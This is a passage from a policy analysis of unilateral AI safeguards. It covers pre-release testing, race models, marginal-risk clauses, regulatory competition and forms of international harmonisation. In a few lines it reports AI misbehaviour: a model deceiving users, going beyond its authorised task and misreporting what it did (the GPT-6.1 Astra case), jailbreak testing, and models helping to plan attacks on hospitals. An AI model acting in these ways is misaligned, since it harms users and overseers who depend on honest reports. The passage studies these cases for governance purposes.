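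A country with a binding rule can face a similar problem. Suppose it requires six weeks of testing before release, and a developer releases its model everywhere else on day 1. The testers find that the model gives dangerous medical advice to users who press it and helps people plan attacks on hospital networks. On day 43 the developer releases a repaired version everywhere, including in the testing country.

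| Harm | Residents of the testing country, days 1–42 | Residents elsewhere, days 1–42 | Everyone, from day 43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous medical advice to a user | Protected, unless they reach the model through a VPN | Unprotected | Mostly protected |
| An attack on a hospital by someone using the model | Unprotected against attackers abroad | Unprotected | Protected from attackers who depend on this model |
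| The same attack, if the developer released the weights on day 1 | Unprotected against attackers abroad | Unprotected | Still exposed to attackers who kept the old copy |

The rule does much less against the hospital attack than against bad medical advice, because it keeps patients in the testing country from using the chatbot but doesn't stop a criminal abroad from using it to shut down their hospital.

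This example uses invented numbers to show how much the order of release matters for the medical advice. Suppose the unrepaired model would harm 20 people a week in the testing country and 100 a week elsewhere, and the repair would prevent 80% of these cases. The next table gives the number of cases in the 26 weeks from day 1.

| What happens | Cases in the testing country | Cases elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
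| No test, released everywhere on day 1 | 520 | 2,600 |
| Six-week test, already on sale elsewhere, repair shipped to all | 80 | 1,000 |
| Six-week test before release anywhere | 80 | 400 |
| Six-week test, repair made only for the testing country | 80 | 2,600 |

People elsewhere avoid 1,600 cases even though they got the model first. They would have avoided 2,200 if the developer had waited, so the late test still gives them about 73% of the benefit. That share is smaller when models are replaced sooner. It would be only 48% if this one were replaced after 13 weeks. People elsewhere would get none of the benefit if the developer made the repair for only one country, so a government that cares about people abroad should worry at least as much about whether the repair reaches them as about who gets the model first.

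Testing protects the country that requires it but leaves it without the model for six weeks. That delay accounts for 120 of the 440 cases the country avoids. Use abroad during those weeks may also reveal flaws that the testers missed.

For attacks on hospitals, an average over 26 weeks can be misleading. An attacker needs to use the unrepaired model only once, and the developer can't undo the damage on day 43. A test for such dangers loses most of its value if the model is already available abroad.

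A market-access rule can't forbid the developer from selling elsewhere first. The country where the developer works has more power to do so, as the United States showed with Fable 5. Other countries have to keep the wait short. If testers can start on a nearly finished version while the developer is still preparing the launch, a six-week test may delay the release by only a few days, and many developers would rather launch once worldwide than launch twice. The test must then also cover any later changes to the model, or the developer will be selling a version that nobody tested.

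### Models in use before any outside test

Developers use new models internally before releasing them. The 30-day period in the American executive order ends on the day a developer plans to share a model with other trusted partners, so the company may already have used it for months. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, it already knew the model was unusually good at hacking, so it must have been running the model internally. No American law required an outside test at that stage. A dishonest employee, a thief or the model itself could have caused harm before any outsider tested the model.

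The EU can do little about a model that an American laboratory keeps for internal use. California can do more because several leading laboratories are there. Its disclosure law, SB 53, requires the largest developers' frameworks to cover internal use, although it leaves the testing to them. For such models, SB 53 may do more for Europeans than the EU's own testing duty.

Withholding the best closed models from attackers doesn't help for long if developers outside the rule release similar open-weight models that are free to download. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

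Both models come from Chinese developers, and China's pre-launch assessment is aimed at public services, not weights that foreigners download. The institute could test the models once they were available, but it could not ask for a fix that would reach every copy.

A test of a closed model is still useful as a warning. Suppose testers find in January that a new closed model can break into a common type of banking software. If open-weight models remain four to seven months behind closed ones, then sometime between May and August attackers will have an open-weight model that can do the same. Banks that learn of the finding in January have at least four months to fix their software. The executive order created a clearinghouse through which the government and companies find software flaws and distribute the repairs.

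The warning helps only those who receive it. If the United States keeps its results secret, a bank in Kenya will learn about the danger only when the attacks begin, unless its software supplier has already released a fix. Publishing every detail would also help attackers, so testers may have to tell software makers first and the public later.

### When several institutes test the same model

A government that relies on another country's test needs to know that it would have obtained a similar result itself. In autumn 2024 the American and British institutes both tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, each using its own set of hacking challenges. The model solved 32.5% of the American challenges, compared with 35% for the best comparison model. It solved 36% of the British apprentice-level challenges, compared with 29% for the best comparison model.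 A government that saw only the American figures would have thought the new model slightly worse at hacking than the best comparison model, when the British figures showed it to be better. The institutes set different tasks, so their results could differ without either having made a mistake.

An international network of institutes has run joint tests to find out how much such choices matter. The tests began in November 2024 with a pilot by the American, British and Singaporean institutes on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

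In the next exercise, which Singapore led in early 2025, participants from Asia, Europe, Africa, Australia and Canada tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, French, Kiswahili and Telugu. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in five categories: privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to bypass the models' safeguards. Both people and an AI model judged the answers.

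The safeguards were stronger in some languages than others, and the differences depended on the type of harm. The AI judge's reliability also varied, so an institute that used only automated grading could get a misleading result in a language its staff don't speak.

A test in English may miss a flaw that affects Telugu speakers. It can also miss a flaw that affects English speakers, because an attacker who is refused in English can ask again in another language. A country that tests in its own language therefore adds useful information even if a larger country has already tested the same model.

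A third exercise, in 2025, covered agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led that on hacking. The participants concentrated on how to run such tests, because the methods were too new for a ranking of models to mean much.

Two countries with the same limit can reach different results for the same agent if their testing institutes allow different numbers of attempts. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of breaking into a test network each time it tries, and the attempts are independent. An institute that allows one attempt will report a success rate of 10%. An institute that allows ten and counts any success will report about 65%, since 1 − 0.9^10 is about 0.65. If both countries forbid the release of agents with a reported success rate above 50%, this agent will pass in the first country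 and fail in the second.

Shared software removes some of these differences. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several national institutes use Inspect, the UK institute's free testing tool, and that 10 other countries have set up similar bodies. But institutes using the same tool can still choose different tasks, languages and numbers of attempts. They must also choose whether to test the model with its filters on, as customers will use it, or off, as someone who stole it might. Unless an institute publishes those choices with its score, another country can't tell whether the result is relevant to its own question, and may have to repeat the test.

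## Whether rivals and other governments weaken their own safeguards in response

In the earlier example of five developers, a rule that halved the risk at two of them lost all its value if the other three became about a third more dangerous. Those three might take more risks if they saw a chance to overtake the competitors that the rule had slowed. Other governments could likewise loosen their own rules to help their companies take the lead.

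### A race that only one team can win

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled this as a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. The model assigns each team a random skill level, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and the others' work counts for nothing. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

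A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the "enmity" between the teams. If enmity is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if it is 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The model's formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and skill ranges from 0 to 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
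| Nobody's skill, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

The first row shows why extra rivals are dangerous. Suppose a team cuts its safety level by 0.1, which raises its chance of winning by 0.05. Against one rival, it had a 50% chance of winning before the cut, so the cut also adds 0.05 to the chance that it wins and causes a disaster. That cancels the gain, so both teams choose complete safety. Against four rivals, it had only a 20% chance of winning, so the same cut adds just 0.02 to its chance of causing a disaster. The teams keep cutting until their safety level reaches 0.4, where winning with such an unsafe AI is no longer worth the extra risk.

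Less hostile teams take fewer risks. If enmity were 0.5 instead of 1, the 60% in the table would fall to 20%.

Knowing how skilled the teams are makes the race more dangerous, because a leader that sees a close rival behind it drops precautions to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams were always safest when they knew nobody's skill, not even their own. They also found that more rivals generally mean more danger, but that adding teams makes a disaster less likely if each team knows only its own skill and skill matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only unskilled teams take big risks, and an unskilled team rarely wins against many others.

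### Whom the safeguard slows down

Teams in the model can choose any safety level. A unilateral safeguard sets a minimum for some of them, and its effect depends on which teams it covers.

Suppose two teams have skills of 1.5 and 1.2, enmity is 1, and each team knows the other's skill. Without a rule, the leader can be sure of winning only if it keeps its safety level at 0.3 or lower. Above that, the runner-up could win by dropping nearly all its precautions.

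| Minimum safety level | Who wins | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Leader | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.4 for the leader only | Runner-up | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.8 for the leader only | Runner-up | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.4 for the runner-up only | Leader | 0.7 | 30% |
| 0.4 for both | Leader | 0.7 | 30% |

A mild rule that binds only the leader increases the danger, because it lets the runner-up win by being reckless. A strict rule for the leader reduces the danger even though the leader loses, because the runner-up can then win while taking fewer risks. A rule that binds only the runner-up works as well as one that binds both, because the leader chooses to be safer than before when no reckless competitor is close behind.

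A country with the leading developer therefore has the most reason to worry about acting alone if its rule covers only developers based there. A market-access rule is less likely to backfire because it can bind both the leader and its closest competitors, provided they all want to sell in that market.

The model also assumes that safety measures always slow development. Watermarking takes some engineering time but hardly delays a developer's next AI model. A competitor that refuses to add watermarks may gain some customers, an ordinary commercial advantage, but it gains almost nothing in the race. The model is more relevant to testing before release, which can cause real delays.

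### What later models changed

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI developers that each have a business worth keeping as well as a prize to win. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to use to make AI more capable, and a catastrophe at any one of them destroys the value of all three.

If all three developers race, they each spend 50% on this research and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one slows almost to a stop, the other two slow to 35% and the risk falls to 57%. A common rule at the same level would reduce the risk to 6%, so one developer's restraint achieves about 27% of the reduction that the common rule would.

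The rivals slow down because they were hurrying partly to beat the developer that has dropped back. But Gan found that, for small changes, rivals speed up if the prize is small compared with the businesses they would keep anyway. Gan's numbers come from an illustrative scenario, and the 75% is an assumption at the pessimistic end of the range. The useful result is that restraint by one developer can make its rivals either more careful or less careful, depending on what they are competing for.

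Developers can also respond to a safeguard by speeding up their own work. In Gan's model, when safety research became more productive, developers sped up, which cancelled 26–34% of the reduction in risk. A regulator looking only for leakage would miss this effect, because nothing moved to another company or country.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and both companies are in danger whenever the more advanced one gets too far ahead of that knowledge. If the danger is low, they race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and they can hold back without any government telling them to. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible, and which one occurs depends largely on what each company expects the other to do.

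In this model, restraint is easier to sustain when safety knowledge advances faster. A country that pays for safety research could therefore make foreign developers more careful, even though its rules don't bind them.

Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion to Armstrong and colleagues about information. In their model, restraint is harder to sustain if companies can hide new capabilities for a while, because a company that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, each team chooses once and cannot react. AI developers release new systems every few months and watch one another closely, so Fudenberg and Koh's model seems a better guide to whether governments should publish test results. Still, publishing could do harm if it showed two developers that they were almost level and each expected the other to race.

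People in a laboratory version of the race behaved roughly as these models suggest. Participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) took their opponent's last move into account, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. They had much less to lose than AI companies do, but the result suggests that if a rule falls hardest on developers who are already behind, they may cut corners on whatever it doesn't cover.

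### Policies that let a developer follow its rivals

Some developers have adopted a *marginal-risk clause*, a policy that lets them relax their own safeguards after a rival releases an unsafe model. The argument for it is that once one dangerous model is available, a second adds little danger.

In April 2025, OpenAI introduced a clause covering cases where another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In such a case, OpenAI said, "we may adjust our requirements" (Fortune, 2025). The company promised to check rigorously first, according to AiNews.

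The argument is reasonable when applied to attackers who try one model after another, but much weaker when applied to accidents, because each developer adds its own risk. Even for attackers, it may not hold if the second model is more capable than the first or available to far more people.

Marginal-risk clauses can make a unilateral safeguard fail even if users don't move to a system the rule doesn't cover, as they did in the leakage examples. Under these clauses, an unsafe release abroad leads the developer at home to lower its standards, which reduces *e* in the net-reduction formula. A country with no rules can therefore weaken protection inside a country that has them. If several developers have such clauses, each could cite the last one to relax its safeguards as a reason to relax its own a little further.

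On July 17, 2026, the EU's AI Office discussed these clauses with companies that have signed its code for general-purpose models. According to Uuk, it told them that a developer could use one only in exceptional circumstances, with appropriate safeguards on evidence and procedure. CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* gives a similar account.

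This keeps the clauses but makes them harder to use. How much harder depends on who decides whether the circumstances are exceptional. A developer that is losing customers to a rival is badly placed to judge whether the rival's model is unsafe. An independent test would be much better evidence, though it might take weeks.

A developer has more freedom to change safeguards that no law requires. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models under the AI Act, says the company also has practices that go beyond its legal duties. OpenAI could drop one of these practices in response to a rival without breaking EU law.

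### The model that OpenAI didn't release

OpenAI confirmed on September 28, 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and too willing to go beyond what users had asked for (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, which measured whether it stayed within its authorised task and how it reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

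No rule made OpenAI's competitors hold back their own AI systems while it fixed the problem. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a developer with close rivals would have released the system anyway. OpenAI had also paused some of its work on Astra in August because of concerns about hacking. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called that possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing work on a model for this reason.

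The September decision probably cost OpenAI less than it seems. The company could keep selling the previous version, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Customers don't want an assistant that misreports its work, so the safety problem was also a commercial one. A better test of restraint would be a model that customers want and that is dangerous mainly to other people. OpenAI also sells in the EU, where since August regulators have been able to order a dangerous model off the market.

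The day after its announcement, OpenAI and five other American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI) joined a voluntary agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves". Gan notes that the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI, and concludes that it won't slow the race.

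The accord may still make each company less afraid that safety work will leave it behind, because its main American competitors have promised similar work. Some developers have asked for more than these promises. OpenAI supports compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop, even if its own models advance more slowly as a result. According to Fudenberg and Koh, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was among the industry leaders who backed a call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei in September to slow the most advanced AI work. However, a company that sincerely wants everyone to slow down can still keep racing until the others do.

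### How governments respond to one another

Governments compete for AI companies, and companies can play them off against each other. In *AI regulation* (2025), Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold argue that this forces governments to choose between two risks. A government can tolerate arbitrage, in which companies work around its rules from abroad, or it can try to close the gaps, for example by applying its law to conduct in other countries. Closing the gaps adds to fragmentation, and companies may have to build a separate product or leave.

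Lancieri and colleagues describe four ways this could turn out.

| Outcome | How it comes about | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| Several local regimes | Governments have their own rules and put up with some arbitrage | Strict consumer protection in the EU, looser rules in the US |
| Harmonisation | The differences become so expensive that governments agree to reduce them | Reviews of international mergers |
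| Unilateral imposition | Companies adopt the strictest large market's rule everywhere | Apple's switch to USB-C chargers |
| Isolation | Governments insist on their own rules whatever the cost | China's controls on training data and foreign AI systems |

They expect governments to insist on independence where it matters most to them, such as over data centres and training data, and to cooperate where it saves money. They also warn that harmonisation isn't always good for the public, because companies could persuade governments to agree on very few rules.

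Marking rules in 2026 look most like the several local regimes in the table, because they differ but a developer can comply with all of them. Two other cases show more clearly what happens when a government worries about falling behind.

### The EU postpones its high-risk duties

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed them until December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery, it moved the date from August 2027 to August 2028.

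When the European Commission proposed the change in November 2025, its main reason for the new dates was that the technical standards companies needed to show compliance weren't ready. The Commission also presented the whole package as a way to cut costs and help European companies compete. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) points out that the Commission's April 2025 plan to make Europe a global leader in AI had already stressed competitiveness.

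The two reasons, missing standards and competition, are hard to separate. Missing standards would justify a delay even if Europe had no competitors, since companies can't easily meet a requirement that nobody has spelled out. But they don't explain why the EU also simplified some duties for smaller organisations. Competition doesn't explain everything either, because the same amendment extended the Act's bans to sexual deepfakes and kept the marking duty, with only a short grace period for existing systems.

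The EU therefore seems to have eased the duties that cost companies most and kept or strengthened cheaper ones that address harms with obvious victims. The duties for high-risk systems are still law, but they could be postponed again, so companies can't be sure the new dates will hold when they decide whether to invest in compliance now.

The EU loosened its own strict rules, partly because it feared that companies elsewhere had an advantage. Critics of unilateral safeguards usually predict a somewhat different response, in which strict rules in one place lead other governments to loosen theirs.

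### Washington tries to override the states

American federal officials have been more open about competition. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but it did not become law. According to Abiri, supporters warned that without the ban the country would lose an AI arms race to China.

In December 2025 the White House took a different approach, ordering the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. It argued mainly that American companies were in a race with foreign adversaries and that fifty different sets of rules would be hard to follow, especially for start-ups.

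The second reason doesn't depend on China, since a start-up in Texas would face the same difficulty even if no foreign company made AI. In Lancieri and colleagues' terms, the order tries to reduce fragmentation inside the United States, and competition with China is the argument for a light national standard instead of a strict one.

An executive order can't repeal a state law, and the states kept legislating. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later the same month, and Illinois followed in 2026, though Colorado retreated. The order has probably discouraged some legislators but not stopped the largest states.

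The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft from June 2026, would override state laws on AI development for three years instead of ten and replace them with federal audits by licensed auditors. The effect on safeguards would depend on the state. People in a state with no AI law would gain some protection, but Californians could lose the public reports that SB 53 requires, unless the federal audits produced something as informative.

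Congress hadn't passed the draft by December 2026, so developers still had to follow state laws. Leading developers release several models a year, so under a three-year freeze, a state that found a new danger in the first month might be unable to legislate until after a dozen or more releases.

The same administration also restricted access to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, which shows that a government can want fewer rules in general and still intervene when a particular model alarms its officials.

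### Would safeguards hand the lead to China?

OpenAI argued against state AI rules in a March 2025 submission to the White House, which described "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". It listed regulatory arbitrage among China's advantages, arguing that American states can enforce their laws much more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones, so strict state laws would slow only the American companies.

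The point about enforcement is sound, since California can't inspect a laboratory in Hangzhou. But it doesn't show that uneven enforcement slows American companies enough to matter, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in how that question is answered.

Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the idea that countries must give up safety rules to win the AI race. The idea assumes that a lead gained by deregulating will last, that rules slow innovation a lot, and that getting ahead without safeguards makes a country safer. Abiri rejects all three assumptions. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems had shrunk from nine percent to two in thirteen months, so a lead gained by deregulating might soon disappear. Clear rules can also help companies by reducing uncertainty, and weak rules at home leave a country more exposed to disinformation, biological weapons and systems that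 nobody can control.

Either side can cite the shrinking gap. Abiri takes it to mean that no lead is worth much. Someone who agrees with OpenAI could answer that a country with a small lead must avoid any delay.

The length of a delay therefore matters more than whether there is one. The British institute estimated that the best closed models were at least four months ahead of open-weight models, including Chinese ones, at hacking. The American review of GPT-5.6 caused a 12-day delay, about a tenth of that lead, and OpenAI could continue working on its next model during the review. But a rule that stopped development for six months could use up the whole lead.

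China also has binding rules, including its pre-launch assessment and labelling duties, while American federal law requires neither. China imposes these safeguards while trying to catch up, which counts against the argument that only democracies carry the burden of safeguards.

China's rules mostly govern what chatbots say to the public and do little to slow the training of more capable models. China's example shows that a country can regulate AI products heavily and remain competitive. It is weaker evidence about the effects of rules on dangerous capabilities, which would cost OpenAI and its competitors the most.

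Safety can also be a reason to keep a lead. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models competition between states, finds that under some conditions the state that is behind won't use a risky technology unless it catches up. A safeguard that let that state catch up could then make the world more dangerous. However, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that two states can more easily sustain a pause if the winner's advantage is small. If Abiri is right that leads don't last, governments have less reason to race than they think.

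But governments act on what they believe about the AI race. In early October 2026, US President Donald Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

### Rules that other governments copied

Governments sometimes respond to stricter rules elsewhere by tightening their own. The best-known case is the EU's privacy law, the GDPR. Brazil passed a data protection law with many of the same features in 2018, the year the GDPR took effect, and other countries have since passed similar laws.

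For AI, the evidence is harder to interpret. The EU, California, China, South Korea and India all introduced rules on marking AI-generated content within a few years of one another. Some certainly knew what the others were doing, but they were also all reacting to the same deepfakes, so the similarities don't prove that anyone copied. The differences, such as India's reliance on platforms and California's exclusion of text, suggest that each government wrote its rule largely for its own purposes.

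The clearest example of safeguards spreading is in the United States, where New York passed nearly the same law on the most powerful models as California, and Illinois then added audits. A developer that already writes safety reports for California can reuse most of that work in New York, so it has less reason to fight the second law than the first. The second legislature can also more easily answer the charge that its law will drive companies away, because they already comply with a similar one.

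## Deciding when harmonisation is needed and in what form

A government should find out whether its safeguard needs other governments' agreement before negotiating with them, because negotiations can take years and give those governments a say in the result. New York's legislators, for example, didn't have to negotiate with California's before passing nearly the same law. The two laws are compatible, and each works without the other.

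### Four questions about a safeguard

1. Can a developer obey this law and the laws elsewhere, if necessary by making separate versions? If not, the governments have to settle the point on which their laws conflict.
2. Does the harm come only from systems that people or businesses in the territory use? If so, the government can act alone and skip the other questions.
3. Does the safeguard work only if one company's system can read another's signals? If so, the companies need a shared technical standard.
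4. Can one careless developer anywhere leave the danger as high as before? If so, the safeguard needs a common minimum rule that binds the developers most likely to be careless.

AI laws directly conflict less often than complaints about fragmentation suggest. In the International Bar Association's *Setting the standards for AI*, the lawyer Robert Dickens describes "very substantial inconsistencies" between new laws. Inconsistent laws cost money, but a developer can usually still obey all of them.

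In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers, which came closer to a conflict. If Britain had required access four weeks before release and American law had prohibited sharing a model until release day, neither company could have launched a model in both countries on the same day, and a second version would have needed its own tests. A short agreement on who tests first would have been enough to fix this.

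| Safeguard | Do laws conflict? | Is the harm local? | Must systems read each other's signals? | Can one careless developer undo it? | What it needs from other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling people that they are talking to a chatbot | No | Yes | No | No | Nothing |
| Watermark detection | Not so far | No | Yes | Yes, for determined deceivers | A shared technical standard |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | They could, over who tests first | No | No | Yes, for attacks | Common methods now, and later a common minimum |
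| Bias audits of hiring software | Rarely | Yes | No | No | At most a shared way to calculate the result |

Chatbot disclosure is an example of what Lancieri and colleagues call "benign fragmentation", which works well when compliance is cheap and companies gain little from using one version everywhere. A company can show different notices in Denmark and Brazil at almost no cost.

Bias audits are local too, though they look more technical. Since 2023, New York City has required a yearly independent audit of software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. The auditor compares how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the women's rate is 70% of the men's, below the 80% threshold that American regulators have long used as a warning sign. The software affects an applicant in Lyon only if an employer there uses it.

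A single worldwide bias audit could protect people less than local audits would. New York's audit compares sexes and racial or ethnic groups, but an auditor in India might also need to check caste, and France restricts the collection of data on ethnicity. Countries could still agree on how to calculate the ratio, so that software companies don't have to write new code for each audit.

Detecting watermarks depends more on agreement between the companies that hold the keys than on agreement between governments. A common requirement to watermark AI text would increase the proportion that is marked, but people who want to deceive could keep using models they have already downloaded that don't add watermarks.

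The case for common rules is strongest for testing models for dangerous abilities, at least when the danger is an attacker who tries one model after another. An agreement wouldn't need many members, because countries with no developer near the frontier would add little, but leaving out China would create a serious gap. Chinese open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones at hacking, so a common rule without China might not delay attackers for long.

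### From shared standards to treaties

A government that needs agreement should try the lightest form that solves its problem, because heavier forms take longer to negotiate and leave members less free to change their minds.

| Form | What governments agree on | What each can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Shared technical standard | How to make or measure something | Whether to require it |
| Common test methods | How to run and report a test | Whether to test, and what result is acceptable |
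| Mutual recognition | Accepting one another's tests or approvals | How to run its own tests, above an agreed minimum |
| Club | A minimum rule for members and worse market access for outsiders | Whether to join, and whether to be stricter |
| Treaty | Duties under international law | Whatever the text leaves open |

Companies in many countries use C2PA, a technical standard for signed metadata, though their governments have never agreed on who must mark what.

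Governments find standards relatively easy to endorse. On September 2, 2026, technology and trade ministers from the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China and the EU, adopted a joint statement (G20, 2026). They supported using AI to compare countries' standards, so that companies repeat fewer tests, and encouraged better methods for measuring AI. They made no commitment to mark AI content or test models before release, and called on members to "preserve national sovereignty" over emerging technologies.

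The ministers also adopted the G20's *Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), which favour relying on each industry's existing law, adding new rules only where that law has a gap, and basing standards on performance. A performance standard might require a detector to find 95% of marked passages of a certain length, without prescribing the kind of watermark. One product can satisfy several such standards more easily than several prescribed designs, provided every country measures performance the same way.

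Before the G20 innovation ministerial, Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* that Washington would ask members not to create new bodies to oversee AI, while Canada wanted to balance innovation with public trust and safety. The final statement neither proposes new bodies nor rules them out. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the agreement "a historic moment of unity" (U.S. Department of Commerce, *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement*, 2026). Agreement was easier to reach because the statement leaves every government free to keep its own rules. G20 leaders were due to meet in Miami in December.

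Even on standards, governments disagree about who should write them. The Carolina Principles refer to "industry-led" standards, but China's vice commerce minister, Jiang Chenghua, told the same meeting that the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Yicai, a Chinese financial news outlet. If companies use one marking standard for China and another elsewhere, a detector built for one may not recognise the other's marks.

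### Common test methods

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together testing bodies from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to the UK government, members renamed it at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025 and made the UK its coordinator.

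The members met again in Seoul in July 2026 (AI Security Institute, 2026). The network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) gives independent evaluators guidance that could make different institutes' results easier to compare.

The network can't make a government test a model or accept another member's result. China isn't a member. The United States is, but *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025) doesn't list it among the participants in the joint tests in different languages. CAISI, the American testing centre, intends to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions, according to its parent agency, NIST (2026). Other members presumably do the same for their own countries, but most of the leading developers are American, so the network would lose more if CAISI withdrew than if another member did.

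### Mutual recognition and the 737 MAX

Aviation relies on mutual recognition. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, countries accept one another's certificates that an aircraft is fit to fly if the issuing country's requirements meet an agreed minimum. For a new type of aircraft, the authority in the manufacturer's country examines the design in detail. Under an EU-US agreement in force since 2011, the other side's authority accepts most of those findings and concentrates on selected matters, such as unfamiliar technology.

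Accepting another authority's approval of an aircraft saves manufacturers from repeating years of tests, but it makes every country dependent on the first authority's work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017. A faulty reading from a single sensor could cause a new control system to push the aircraft's nose down. The FAA had delegated much of the assessment to Boeing's own employees, and foreign authorities had largely relied on the FAA.

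Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the model the day after the second crash, the EU a day later and the United States the day after that. The EU's aviation agency then reviewed the design itself and let the aircraft return to service in January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA did. Mutual recognition continued, but European regulators became less willing to rely on the FAA's findings and have examined new American designs more closely since.

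Mutual recognition of AI tests would start from a weaker position because governments have no agreed minimum standard for testing dangerous abilities, and the American centre, CAISI, may not look independent to its partners. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that CAISI had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had staff reporting to the White House.

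AI developers do much of the safety testing of their own models, as Boeing did with its aircraft. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that AI safety claims still rely entirely on evaluations by developers or by evaluators they select. "Entirely" is too strong, since government institutes also test some models.

A weak AI test may also go unnoticed for longer. Everyone knew which aircraft had crashed, but if someone attacks a bank with help from a model that passed a weak test, investigators may never learn which model it was.

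Some of the legal groundwork exists. The AI Act allows bodies in other countries to assess high-risk systems for the EU market if the EU has an agreement with that country. Singapore and Finland have recognised each other's security labels for smart home devices since 2021. But neither arrangement covers tests of the most powerful AI models.

A more cautious option is for a regulator to use another country's evidence but make its own decision. In the United Nations University article on arbitrage, Marwala proposes that developers keep "governance passports", auditable records of how they trained, tested and monitored each model, as a condition of market access. A regulator in Nairobi could then read the results of a British test and repeat only the parts it doubted. This would save the regulator less time than full recognition, but it wouldn't have to approve a model just because Britain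 had.

### Clubs and the Montreal Protocol

Mutual recognition doesn't reach countries that have no tests to recognise. A club puts pressure on them by making it costly to stay out.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that didn't join. Without these restrictions, a non-member could have kept making the chemicals and taken over the members' customers. Members had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members. The treaty later also restricted exports of the chemicals to non-members and imports of products that contained them, such as refrigerators. Members could exempt a non-member that met the same limits.

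An example with invented numbers shows why such a club needs enough members at the start. Suppose each of ten equal countries earns 2 a year from trade with each of the others, and meeting the club's rule costs a member 4 a year. Members trade only with members, and outsiders only with outsiders.

| Other countries already in the club | Earnings if the tenth country joins | Earnings if it stays out |
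|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 9 | 14 | 0 |

A country does better by joining only once the club already has six members, and each new member after that makes joining more attractive for the rest. A club that starts with three members may therefore never grow, even though all ten countries would be reluctant to leave if they had all joined.

The Montreal Protocol avoided the slow start by requiring ratification from at least 11 countries, together accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals, before it took effect. It also gave developing countries ten more years to comply, and in 1990 members agreed to set up a fund to help them pay for it. Every UN member state has since joined. The protocol's actual trade restrictions covered only certain goods, so countries outside it lost much less than in the example.

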